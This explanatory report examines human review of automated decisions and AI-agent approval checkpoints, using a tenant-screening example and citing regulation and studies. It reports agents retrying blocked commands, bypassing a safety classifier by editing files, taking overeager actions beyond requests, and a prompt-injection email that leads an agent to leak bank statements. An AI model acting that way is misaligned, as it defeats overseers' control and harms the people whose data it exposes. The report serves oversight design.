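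WIE International, a Dutch foundation, is challenging decisions that are made far more often. It claims that Uber breaches Article 22 by automatically setting drivers' pay and allocating rides. If a court agrees that these decisions are significant, it is hard to see how people could review each one in the time a passenger is willing to wait. Uber would then have to rely on an exception or change how the system works.

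### The EU's AI Act and California's rules

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to their risk. Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems, whether or not they make solely automated decisions. This oversight is meant to "prevent or minimise the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights". The Act's list of high-risk systems includes those that evaluate people's creditworthiness, so the letting company's agent might count as one.

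Article 14 mainly requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limitations, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny), override its output and stop it. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, explains that organisations using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

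Article 14 doesn't require a person to confirm each output, with narrow exceptions such as remote biometric identification. It also lets the oversight measures vary with the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, so the risk-based view fits Article 14 better than Article 22. A letting agent with an effective stop button could satisfy part of Article 14 even if every refusal were still solely automated. If a clerk reviews each file properly, the refusals fall outside Article 22, but the provider must still build in the controls that Article 14 requires.

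Under the Act as adopted, these duties would apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. The GDPR's rules on automated decisions apply regardless of that timetable.

California defines human involvement in its privacy regulations on automated decision-making technology, which cover significant decisions about housing, lending, education, employment and healthcare. Under this definition, the reviewer must know how to interpret and use the technology's output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

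This definition is close to the Working Party's standard, including the requirement to look beyond the output. Unlike the AEPD's list, it doesn't mention independence or workload, although a reviewer with only a few seconds per file can hardly analyse it. The rules don't cover a tool whose output only informs a decision in which a person is involved in this way. Businesses in California therefore have much the same incentive as those in Europe to exaggerate what their reviewers do.

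### The capacity sum

Reviewers need enough time to meet any of these standards. The AEPD gives the example of a person who must supervise decisions on 100 reports of 100 pages each in a day. That comes to 10,000 pages, or about 21 pages a minute over eight hours, which is not feasible however well qualified the person is.

The letting company's workload looks more manageable. If a clerk needs six minutes per application, 200 applications a day take 20 hours to review. If each clerk can do six hours of concentrated review a day, the company needs four people. A single clerk working eight hours would have 2.4 minutes per file to look at the payslip, bank statements, credit report and reference as well as the agent's assessment.

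The hours spent on review affect the business case for the agent. Suppose that assessing an application without the agent takes 15 minutes, or 50 hours a day in total. If meaningful review takes 20 hours, the agent saves 30. A company that expects to save all 50 is planning for solely automated decisions, even if it calls its clerks reviewers.

If the company saves time by sending only the refusals to a clerk, the agent can still refuse people without review. When forty people apply for one flat, automatically accepting one means refusing the other 39. The company could instead slow the agent down to the speed of its reviewers, which is 80 applications a day for one clerk working eight hours. But if 200 arrive each day, the backlog grows by 120 a day, and the pressure to read faster grows with it. The Dutch authority asks whether reviewers have a minimum number of decisions to assess each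 day.

Surveys of businesses reveal little about the pressures on human reviewers. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites government research in which 84 per cent of organisations using AI said they checked automated outputs and 2 per cent reported no oversight. Not all of this AI makes decisions about people, and the ICO notes that oversight practices vary widely. It also suggests that few businesses report solely automated decisions because many of their systems retain some human involvement. But if a clerk has only two minutes to review each file, some of those businesses may be making solely automated decisions without realising it.

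### A reviewer who always agrees

Suppose the clerks have enough time, training and authority, and one day they agree with all 200 recommendations. Their agreement doesn't show whether their involvement was meaningful, because the agent may have been right every time or the clerks may have been rubber-stamping its output. Their involvement is meaningful if they read each file and would have changed a bad recommendation, even though none came up. The decisions are solely automated if the clerks have stopped reading the files, even if every decision is correct.

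The simplest measure is the override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers change. In its draft, the Dutch authority treats this rate as a starting point for further investigation. The EDPS (2026), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, lists it alongside the error detection rate. But an override rate of zero is hard to interpret without knowing how often the agent is wrong.

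Suppose the agent makes one error in 1,000 applications, errors are independent, and careful clerks catch them all. The chance that these clerks override nothing in a day of 200 applications is then 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82 per cent. Clerks who approve everything unread never override the agent, so one day without overrides barely distinguishes them from careful clerks. Over 20 working days, or 4,000 applications, the careful clerks' chance of overriding nothing falls to about 2 per cent.

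If the agent is wrong 5 per cent of the time, as in the running example, a single day without an override is enough to raise serious doubts about the clerks' reviews. Even clerks who catch only half the errors would get through 200 applications without an override only about 0.6 per cent of the time. The company therefore needs to know the agent's error rate, and it cannot learn this from the clerks' approvals because it does not yet know whether the clerks are really checking the applications.

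One way to check whether clerks are deferring to the agent is to have a second person assess a random sample of applications without seeing its recommendation. The clerks can also decide some cases before they see it, a technique the Dutch draft calls "cognitive forcing". If these independent decisions match the agent's, the clerks' usual agreement is probably genuine, although the people and the agent may all be relying on the same wrong credit report. If the clerks often differ from the agent when they decide first but never after seeing its recommendation, they are deferring to it.

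The most direct test is to plant errors, which the Dutch authority calls "mystery shopping". The company could add ten fictitious applications in which the agent's recommendation is based on another person's credit report. A clerk who catches half of such errors would miss all ten only about once in a thousand tests. The planted errors have to resemble the agent's real mistakes, since a clerk who notices a missing page may still miss debts that belong to someone else. The company must also keep entries about the fictitious applicants out of the shared database.

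Ordinary records can also help. A clerk who approved 200 applications in 40 minutes spent an average of 12 seconds on each, which is too short for meaningful review. A file that stayed open for six minutes is much weaker evidence of how carefully the clerk reviewed it, because the clerk may have been doing something else. Specific reasons for agreeing with the agent, or a question to an applicant about an unexplained payment, are better evidence of review. Successful complaints can reveal errors that the clerks missed, but an absence of complaints is weak evidence of good review when applicants don't know why they were refused.

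Frequent overrides do not prove that a review is good either. Some people distrust algorithms even when they know the algorithms are more accurate, and a clerk with that distrust may replace sound recommendations with worse decisions. Monitoring can also discourage reviewers from disagreeing, as the Polish case suggests. The letting company should therefore tell its clerks that it tests them with planted errors and that it will not punish anyone for overriding the agent in good faith.

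## Approval before an agent acts

A clerk can change an agent's recommendation only if the agent waits for the clerk's answer. The company can enforce that wait by putting the checkpoint in the software that carries out the agent's actions, which then holds them until someone approves. If the only checkpoint is a line in the prompt telling the language model to ask first, the model may act without asking.

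### From proposed action to recorded answer

A language model produces text and cannot send an email itself. When it "calls a tool", it writes the tool's name and details such as the recipient, subject and message. Ordinary software then reads this text and sends the email, so the software can stop a call before it takes effect.

Suppose the letting company's agent has assessed an application and proposes to email a refusal. The software intercepts the call that would send the email, checks it against the company's rules, and runs it, rejects it or asks a person. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, advises customers to sort an agent's actions by impact and reversibility into those it performs alone, those it performs while notifying someone, and those that need approval. Customers write this classification into policies outside the model, and an automated filter removes forbidden actions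 before they reach a reviewer.

A fixed rule is enough to decide when to ask for approval if the tool's name shows what the call does. The letting company's agent has three kinds of call with outside effects, so a rule that lists them covers them all. General tools, such as a web browser, are harder. The software may have only the screen position of the agent's next click, which could open a menu or submit a form containing someone's medical history. A classifier, often a second AI model, then has to decide from the context whether to ask for approval.

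If a person has to decide, the software pauses the task and displays the proposed call. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends short, clear requests instead of long logs or raw data. For a refusal, the screen could show the recipient, the letter and the grounds, with links to the documents and a warning if the dates of birth don't match. The software should take these details from the call itself and from the company's records, because if the agent writes the summary, whatever misled the agent will also mislead the reviewer.

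Once the reviewer approves, the software must run exactly the call the reviewer saw. If the agent changes the recipient, it needs a new approval. Approvals should expire, since the applicant may send a corrected payslip before the email goes out. If nobody answers the approval request, the email should stay unsent. The software records the call, what the screen showed, who answered and when. Uber lacked enough evidence of this kind when it had to show the Amsterdam court what its reviewers had contributed.

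The software also needs to enforce a refusal, because the agent may look for another route. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report from the company behind ChatGPT, describes tests of Auto-review, a feature of its coding agent in which a second model checks certain commands. Each test began just after Auto-review had blocked an action. At maximum reasoning effort, the older model GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5 per cent of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command, while GPT-6 Astra did so in none. But when the obstacle was a warning or access error in the workplace software, Sol tried another way of completing the task in 64 per cent of runs and Astra in 19 per cent. Most of these situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI ran the tests without its other safeguards. Still, if a reviewer stops the letting company's agent from emailing a file, the software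 should also stop it from copying the file into the shared database.

### Telling the model to ask first

The company could instead just write "ask before you send anything" in the agent's instructions. The model would then have to follow the instruction throughout a long task and recognise each case it covers. It might not treat a database entry as sending something, or a hidden command in an uploaded document might mislead it into treating the clerk's approval as already given. If the model gets this wrong, nothing else blocks the call.

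OpenAI trains its agents to ask for confirmation before consequential actions. Its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reported that the agent asked before 91.0 per cent of relevant actions, which the company considered an underestimate because of flaws in the test. For critical actions, such as financial transactions, the rate was between 99.9 and 100 per cent.

OpenAI made its 2026 tests deliberately harder by placing its models in realistic workplace software with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complex permissions. It compared how often things went wrong with and without a written policy on when the model should ask.

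| Unwanted outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised outside communication | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The policy prevented about four-fifths of Sol's unauthorised transactions. For Astra, it made little difference to outside communications and none to data leaks, which matter most for personal data. This may be because a model recognises when it is making a payment but may not detect a stranger's address in a file it attaches. These rates come from tests designed to provoke mistakes, so they don't show how often such mistakes happen in everyday use.

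Unlike fixed rules, instructions can cover actions nobody foresaw, such as clicking a new button on a website, so it makes sense to use both. If the letting company's agent asked before 91 per cent of its 600 outside actions, it would take the other 54 without asking. A separate classifier that caught 90 per cent of those would leave five or six, but that catch rate is only realistic if the classifier and the agent tend to miss different things. Two language models reading the same misleading document may well make the same mistake.

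### Limits that make asking unnecessary

The company doesn't need to ask about an action the agent cannot take. Under the principle of least privilege, an agent gets only the tools and data its task requires. In IMDA's example, a coding assistant that already has the latest software documentation may not need to search the web. IMDA also advises that users should not be able to give an agent more permissions than they have themselves. The AEPD applies the principle to each step, so an agent doesn't need the recipient's name to check an email's grammar or an analysis of the text to send it. Similarly, the letting company's agent doesn't need anyone's bank statements to order a credit report.

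The AEPD suggests that a list of permitted tools include each service's version, how reliable it is and which contexts it suits. A list also blocks calls to services that the model has made up. But one broad entry can make the list ineffective. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, lets users write rules specifying which commands it may run without asking. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), nearly half of active command-line users had written such a rule by June 2026, and many of the rules allowed any Python program, which in practice permits almost anything. If the letting company put a web browser on its list, the agent could send messages from a webmail page and bypass every restriction on the email tool.

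Spending caps limit the damage from repeated mistakes. If a credit report costs €2, a daily cap of €400 stops a looping agent after 200 reports, but all 200 could be on the wrong people. Limiting the agent to one report per application protects privacy better, as does limiting how many applicants' files it can open during one task.

Credentials, the passwords and digital keys that give access to other systems, can also be made to expire. If the agent has a permanent key to the tenancy database, someone who finds it in the agent's memory can still use it next month. A key that expires when the agent finishes an application is much less useful to a thief. The AEPD recommends one-time tokens for outside services, partly to keep an agent from giving consent or signing contracts on the user's behalf. However, IMDA notes that current systems typically assign fixed permissions in advance, whereas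 agents in complex settings need permissions that change with the task. A small company's supplier may not offer such permissions yet.

### When to ask

Limits can't tell whether a permitted action is a good one. When the agent refuses the wrong applicant, it uses the email tool exactly as the company intended. For cases like this, the AEPD recommends requiring approval on four grounds:

- **High impact:** the agent wants to edit sensitive data, make a final decision in a field such as healthcare or law, or do something that could create legal liability.
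- **Irreversible:** it wants to delete data permanently, send a message or make a payment.
- **Unusual:** it opens a database outside its area of work, or chooses a delivery route twice as long as the median.
- **Set by the user:** the user has asked to approve certain actions, such as purchases above a set amount.

IMDA had published the same four grounds a month earlier. They cover every outside effect in the letting company's process. The refusal has a high impact. Nobody can unsend the email or undo the disclosure to the credit bureau that the applicant was looking for a flat. Other agencies may copy the assessment before the company corrects it.

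Users' own settings should let them add to the checkpoints the organisation requires, but not remove any. A busy clerk may be happy to let the agent send refusals unchecked, but the applicant would suffer most of the harm from a mistake. The AEPD and IMDA both describe user settings as additions to the organisation's checkpoints.

The number of approval requests depends heavily on where the company places its checkpoints. If the agent asks at every tool call, it makes 2,400 requests a day. A clerk with six hours to review them would have nine seconds for each, and someone who answers that many prompts soon stops reading them. If the agent asks only before actions with outside effects, it makes 600 requests, which leaves the clerk 36 seconds for each.

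Suppose the company uses a classifier instead of a fixed rule to find those 600 calls, and it recognises 90 per cent of them. The other 60 go ahead without approval. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one of an applicant's three outside actions goes unreviewed is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent, which affects about 54 applicants a day. Thirty of the 600 calls concern the ten applicants with a wrong recommendation, and the classifier would miss three of those on average. A fixed rule is clearly better here because it catches all 600. A classifier makes sense for an agent that works through a browser, where no such rule is available.

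The company could also request fewer approvals. If it limited the agent to one credit report per application, it might let the agent order reports without approval. The clerk could then approve the database entry and the answer together, before either takes effect. That would leave 200 requests a day and 108 seconds for each, while a proper review of an application takes six minutes in this example. For automated processes that greatly affect people's rights, the AEPD suggests considering a check by two different people, which would double the work.

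### The Rule of 2

Checkpoints are especially important where an outsider could take control of the agent, the risk that the Rule of 2 addresses. The AEPD illustrates the rule with an agent that answers emails automatically, which has all three properties the rule covers. Anyone can write to the mailbox, so the agent may read a message that contains an attack. It can also open sensitive information on the user's systems, and it can act without asking.

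If a single email asks an ordinary question about an invoice but also contains a hidden request for the user's last three bank statements, the agent may attach the statements to its reply.

Removing any one of the three properties breaks the attack. The AEPD sets out what each option requires:

- An agent that reads uncontrolled messages and can open sensitive files must not take any automatic action without human supervision.
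- An agent that has sensitive data and acts automatically may only work with information whose integrity and security the organisation can guarantee.
- An agent that reads uncontrolled messages and acts automatically must have no access to sensitive information or personal data.

Taken literally, the last option hardly exists for email, since almost every message contains personal data about its sender.

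The ban on unsupervised action covers effects inside the organisation as well as outside it. The AEPD's examples include changing the agent's long-term memory and copying sensitive information to another internal location. A checkpoint only on sending would stop the reply with the bank statements, but the agent could still save the attacker's instruction in its memory and follow it a week later while working on trusted files. The company would also have to require approval for writing to memory, or keep text from outside messages out of the memory.

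The letting company's agent has all three properties too, but the company could split the work between two agents. One reads the documents and can only fill in a form with fixed fields, such as monthly income and date of birth. The other never sees the documents and writes the assessment from the form. An attacker could still get a false income onto the form, but couldn't use a number field to pass on an instruction to send out everyone's bank statements. The split therefore reduces the need for supervision, but someone still has to check the income.

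### How products handle approval

OpenAI's browsing agents combine confirmations with user takeover. When the agent asks for confirmation, the user can inspect its work, correct it or redirect it. In the 2025 version, the agent also paused on sensitive sites, such as email or banking, if the user left the conversation. During takeover, the user controls the browser directly, for instance to type a password. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Transforms ChatGPT Into an AI Agent* quotes the company as saying that ChatGPT doesn't collect or store what users enter during these sessions. Takeover can therefore protect data that a confirmation can't, because an agent asking to submit a form already has the information on it.

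OpenAI also tested the agent on eight tasks with a high risk of sharing sensitive data by mistake, and it passed them all. With so few tests, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 31 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. In another ten tests, the agent refused every time to make high-stakes decisions, such as those about housing, based on highly sensitive personal data. It might therefore refuse to screen tenants for a letting company. On its help page, OpenAI acknowledges that its safeguards don't eliminate all risks.

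In Microsoft's Magentic-UI, an open-source research prototype released in 2025, the user and the agent agree on a plan before work begins, and the user can edit its steps. The system also prompts the user for approval before actions that may be hard to undo, and the user can take over the browser at any time.

Anthropic has gone furthest in replacing human approval with a classifier. Claude Code used to ask before running commands or changing files. Users who tired of this could either configure an isolated environment, which took effort, or turn off every prompt, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In August 2026, the company made a third option, auto mode, the default for new sessions on most of its paid plans for individuals and teams. In October, it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps.

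In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier checks each tool call for actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. If it blocks a call, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. The classifier should never allow some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address, even if the user wants them. To proceed, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

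Anthropic compared the classifier with human reviewers in a study with 1,053 paid testers. One permission prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6 per cent of these commands, and the classifier blocked 89 per cent of them. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own projects. Less obvious cases than these are harder for a classifier.

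Test results for the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode vary widely. BestHub's *What Problem Does Claude Code's Auto Mode Actually Solve?* reports that in earlier tests the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 real requests. It missed 5.7 per cent of 1,000 artificial data leaks and 17 per cent of 52 overeager actions, in which the agent went beyond what the user wanted. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for overeager actions could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a miss rate of 81 per cent in a stress test with 128 ambiguous scenarios, partly because the agent could bypass the classifier by editing files to make risky changes.

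Anthropic later strengthened the classifier with the help of Apollo Research, a British AI safety company that attacked it with artificial examples. The miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent, and the improvement held up on attacks that Anthropic had not seen. Trajectory Labs separately tested three Claude models in auto mode with hidden instructions, and none of the attacks succeeded. Without auto mode, an average of only 0.09 per cent succeeded, so the test shows little about what the classifier adds. Auto-review made a much clearer difference for GPT-5.6 Sol, reducing attackers' success rate from 19.03 per cent with full access to 5.83 per cent.

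Auto mode also seems to do better in real use. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent in auto mode. But the controlled study is better evidence, because these users chose the mode themselves, and those who chose manual approval may have done so because their work was riskier.

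Auto mode is still unsuitable for reviewing decisions about people. Suppose the letting company's agent emails an applicant a refusal based on someone else's credit report. The email goes to the right address, contains no secrets and does what the company asked for, so it has nothing in it that a classifier for dangerous actions is designed to stop.

Singapore's government is stricter than Anthropic. Its digital ministry said in a parliamentary answer that organisations should not allow high-stakes or irreversible actions without human review (MDDI, 2026). Since IMDA counts sending messages as irreversible, a person would have to approve every email an agent sends. However, according to the framework's first version, continuous human oversight of all agent workflows becomes impractical at scale, and it recommends automated monitoring alongside approvals. The framework is guidance, and MDDI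 plans to adjust it as regulators learn how organisations use agents.

The Rule of 2 has the same tension, because the AEPD asks for human supervision, which a classifier doesn't provide. If the letting company replaced a good classifier with a clerk who clicks "approve" 600 times a day, it might comply with the rule but become easier to attack. It would do better to have software block emails to unknown addresses and screen uploads for hidden instructions, so that the clerk has time to judge the refusals.

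### Does approving a plan approve every decision under it?

Asking a clerk to approve the agent's plan once each morning takes less time than asking for approval 200 times. The letting company might argue that by approving the plan, the clerk has approved every decision the agent makes under it that day. This is true only if the clerk understood the plan, the plan determines the outcomes, and nothing relevant changes afterwards.

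The clerk probably doesn't understand what a plan such as "check each applicant's finances and background, then reply" involves, because it doesn't mention the credit report or the database that other agencies use. The company can reply that a better plan would name every tool, source and recipient, and that people do seem to engage with plans. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans they see but only 3 per cent of individual permission requests. IMDA adds that letting people edit a plan may be more productive than asking them only to accept or reject it. This is a good reply, but a high rejection rate doesn't prove that people understood the plans they accepted, and programmers know their own projects better than a clerk knows 200 applicants.

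A plan such as "Refuse applicants who seem unreliable" leaves the decision to the agent, so even a clerk who fully understands the plan may not know what it will lead to. The company could instead tell the agent to refuse anyone whose monthly income is less than three times the rent. By the ICO's reasoning about payment cards, the person who set this rule made the decision, and the system only applies it. That works if the income is a verified number. If the agent has to decide whether a freelancer's irregular payments or a parent's monthly transfer count as income, it is evaluating the applicant again. The company can test a plan by giving it to two careful people along with the same application. If they can't predict the outcome without running the agent, the plan doesn't determine it.

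The assumption that nothing relevant changes between approval and action is the hardest to defend, because an agent chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one. When the clerk approves the plan, the agent hasn't yet ordered the credit reports, and many of the day's applications haven't arrived. The best defence is that software can hold the agent to the plan by requiring new approval before the agent uses another tool, contacts someone else or exceeds a set amount. This deals with changes in what the agent does, but not with unexpected data. If the bureau returns a namesake's report, the agent can follow the plan exactly and still refuse an applicant because of someone else's credit history.

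Meaningful human involvement requires the reviewer to consider the data behind each decision, and a clerk who approves a plan before the data exist can't do that. A defender of the argument might point out that managers answer for what their staff do under an approved policy. The letting company likewise answers for its agent, whether or not anyone approved a plan, but accountability alone doesn't make human involvement meaningful.

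Plan approval can still save the company a lot of work. It can cover the 1,800 internal calls and, with a limit of one report per application, the 200 credit reports. The clerk would still have to approve each applicant's database entry and the answer sent to them.

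## How well human reviewers catch errors

The agent makes ten wrong recommendations a day, and the value of the clerk's approval depends on how many of them the clerk notices. In recent experiments, people supervising AI agents caught between about one in seven and three in five of the problems.

### Five reasons for missing the same error

Suppose the agent recommends refusing a rental applicant because of a namesake's debts, and the clerk approves. The clerk may have trusted the agent too readily (automation bias) or become less attentive after having to approve too many actions (approval fatigue). But even a fresh and sceptical clerk would approve the refusal if the screen left out the date of birth on the credit report, if there were only 36 seconds to read the file, or if the manager didn't tolerate overrides. The applicant loses the flat whatever the cause, so the company has to change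 the conditions of the review to find out which one was responsible.

| Cause | What would reveal it |
|---|---|
| Automation bias | The clerk spots the error when assessing the file without the agent's recommendation |
| Approval fatigue | The clerk spots it at the start of a shift but not after 150 files |
| Lack of information | The clerk misses it until the screen shows the credit report itself |
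| Lack of time | The clerk spots it when given six minutes instead of one |
| Lack of authority | The clerk notices it and approves anyway |

Each cause needs a different remedy. Training against automation bias doesn't help a clerk who can't see the date of birth, nor does a longer break help one who is afraid of the manager. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes Robodebt, an Australian scheme that sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients. Staff could in theory override the system, but managers set targets that rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy, so many employees processed them without a proper review.

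*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with how agents handled files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking, in some cases because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. People may therefore stop reading prompts partly because the prompts contain so little information, in which case asking less often would solve only part of the problem.

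Automation bias is easiest to see when reviewers have the evidence and the skill to judge it. In a 2023 study that the EDPS cites, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Although they could all see the images, their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, whatever their level of experience.

### Personal data in an agent's messages

Zhang, Guo and Li (2024), in *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI*, tested whether people notice when an agent discloses too much. They gave each of 300 US adults one of six scenarios, such as answering a friend who wants help with a job application. Participants wrote their own message, read one by an agent, and chose their own, the agent's or "both look good". All six agent messages contained sensitive information that didn't belong there, but the researchers mentioned privacy only after participants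 had chosen. Participants then rated how harmful each disclosure was, so the researchers judged each person's choice by that person's own standards.

On average, the participants' own drafts disclosed 15.7 per cent of the information they later rated as harmful, while the messages they accepted disclosed 55.0 per cent. The second figure treats "both look good" as accepting the agent's message, which makes sense for a product that sends the draft unless the user objects. It falls to 38.4 per cent if only people who preferred the agent's message are counted. 28.3 per cent of participants rejected the agent's draft and gave privacy as a reason. Many of the others judged it by its tone or wording.

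These people had enough information, because the whole message was on the screen. Automation bias isn't the full explanation either, since some preferred the agent's writing and nobody had asked them to look for leaks. The study is therefore better evidence of how ordinary users check a draft email than of how trained reviewers would perform. Its rates don't show how often agents leak data, because the researchers chose messages that contained leaks, and the models that wrote them are now several generations old. Real users may do worse than the participants, who had just thought about what to disclose in their own drafts.

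Participants in the study saw the most harm in disclosures about their own finances and travel plans. On average, they considered it less harmful, or not harmful at all, when a therapist posted details of a patient's recovery on Facebook. Even an attentive user may therefore let through a message that harms someone else. At the letting company, this risk applies to every applicant, because none of them is the user.

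In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated agent as it handled a day of their email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the user's request. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 per cent of this overreach. Twelve of the 34 let the agent read private messages, and 30 let it phone the airport although nobody had asked for a call. They spent about eight seconds on each action.

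A second group decided only on the ten actions a model referred to them, which included all seven cases of overreach. They blocked 53.9 per cent of the overreach, so fewer prompts didn't lead to better decisions. A third group wrote standing rules and blocked about 20 percentage points less than the people who reviewed every action. They had set most of their rules to "ask", and when asked, they approved two-thirds of the overreach. All three groups felt similarly in control. However, some participants may have welcomed an action they hadn't requested, such as a look at their bank transactions to plan a travel budget, so not every approval was necessarily a lapse.

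### Confidence and attention

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied errors that appear on screen without any warning. Thirty-six people with at least basic knowledge of Python completed programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a mistake but still passed the automatic checks, which participants knew covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of 71 such mistakes, or 39 per cent. In 79 per cent of the tasks where they did not fix the mistake, they rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five. Having the letting company's software ask the clerk "Are you sure?" would therefore be of little use.

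Checks that pass can also mislead reviewers in everyday work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that some developers treat test results as a guarantee that an agent's code is correct. A clerk could similarly take a green tick next to "credit report received" as proof that the agent has the right person's report, even though the tick doesn't show whose report it is.

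An obvious failure made people more careful, but apparently not for long. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden mistakes that came directly after a task in which the checks had failed, but only one of 11 when there was a correct task in between. These numbers are small, though the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. If the result holds up, a clerk who has just caught a bad recommendation will read the next file closely but may relax soon after.

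The best evidence on approval fatigue comes from Anthropic's comparison of its classifier with paid testers. The testers rejected about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Long sessions may have differed from short ones in other ways, so fatigue might not explain the whole drop. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was replacing these prompts with a classifier. At 108 seconds per request, the letting company's clerk would reach the fiftieth request after an hour and a half.

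However, fatigue can't be the main problem in this study, because the testers missed about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in their sessions. They had no stake in the project and may not have recognised the danger.

### Discriminatory recommendations

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, tested whether professionals correct an AI system that discriminates. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. About a third decided without AI. Another third received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest from a "generic" one that favoured men and, to a lesser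 extent, Germans. The researchers told participants which system they had and warned users of the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the fair AI and the generic AI equally often. Those who decided alone slightly favoured women. The fair AI removed this preference, but professionals who used the generic AI discriminated against women and Italians. Neither the warning nor the power to choose differently prevented this.

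Yet the professionals often rejected the AI's advice. Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. The researchers call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. The professionals often had their own reasons for disagreeing, including preferences for certain groups, and some of the AI's bias still affected their choices.

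The experiment paid participants according to how well their chosen applicant performed, not for treating applicants fairly, so it shows what overseers do when their job is to pick the best candidate. Real employers usually want the best candidate too. In follow-up interviews, participants said they put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. They also asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. Professionals with clear instructions to look for discrimination might do better, but the experiment didn't test this. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

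### What approval rates reveal

Outside experiments, users of Claude Code accepted 93 per cent of its permission prompts according to an article Anthropic published in March 2026, and 97 per cent according to its August announcement. Anthropic also reported that 62 per cent of users had at some point bypassed the prompts or told the software not to ask again about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

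A high approval rate does not prove that reviewers are careless, because most requests are harmless. The EDPS reports that Spanish police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95 per cent of cases. A clerk at the letting company who made no mistakes would agree with the agent just as often. Anthropic's planted commands are more informative than its 97 per cent approval rate, because the company knew how many there were to catch.

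Users may also approve actions freely because they supervise the agent in another way. Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy found that new users let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, and very experienced users in more than 40 per cent. Over a similar range of experience, the rate at which users interrupted the agent rose from 5 to about 9 per cent, according to a summary on the website jc-aiwiki. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* says these users let the agent run and step in when something seems unusual. Anthropic cautions, in text that appears in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that part of the change may simply be people adjusting the default settings to suit them.

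There is little evidence on whether watching an agent makes up for careless approval. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers, suggests as a hypothesis for future research that those who watch and interrupt the agent read approval requests less closely. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 70.1 per cent of the software practitioners surveyed said they pay more attention when the work is important or risky. But people judge their own vigilance poorly, as the confident programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* showed. Watching is also harder for the letting company's clerk than for a programmer with one agent on the screen, because an email to one of 200 applicants is sent before the clerk can interrupt.

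### How many errors get through

If the clerk catches 60 per cent of the ten wrong recommendations made each day, four get through. At 30 per cent, close to the share of Zhang and colleagues' participants who spotted the leak and rejected the draft, seven get through. Over 20 working days, the missed errors would affect 80 applicants at the higher catch rate and 140 at the lower.

The clerk can also turn a correct recommendation into a mistake. Catching six errors a day reduces the total only if the clerk wrongly changes fewer than six of the 190 correct recommendations, or about 3.2 per cent. In Yan's study, participants who reviewed every action blocked 5.9 per cent of the actions the task required. A clerk who rejected correct recommendations at that rate would create 11 new errors a day and, with the four missed, leave 15 in total, compared with 10 if the agent worked alone. The rate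 may differ for tenant assessments, since Yan's participants supervised a travel assistant, but the letting company should measure both kinds of mistake.

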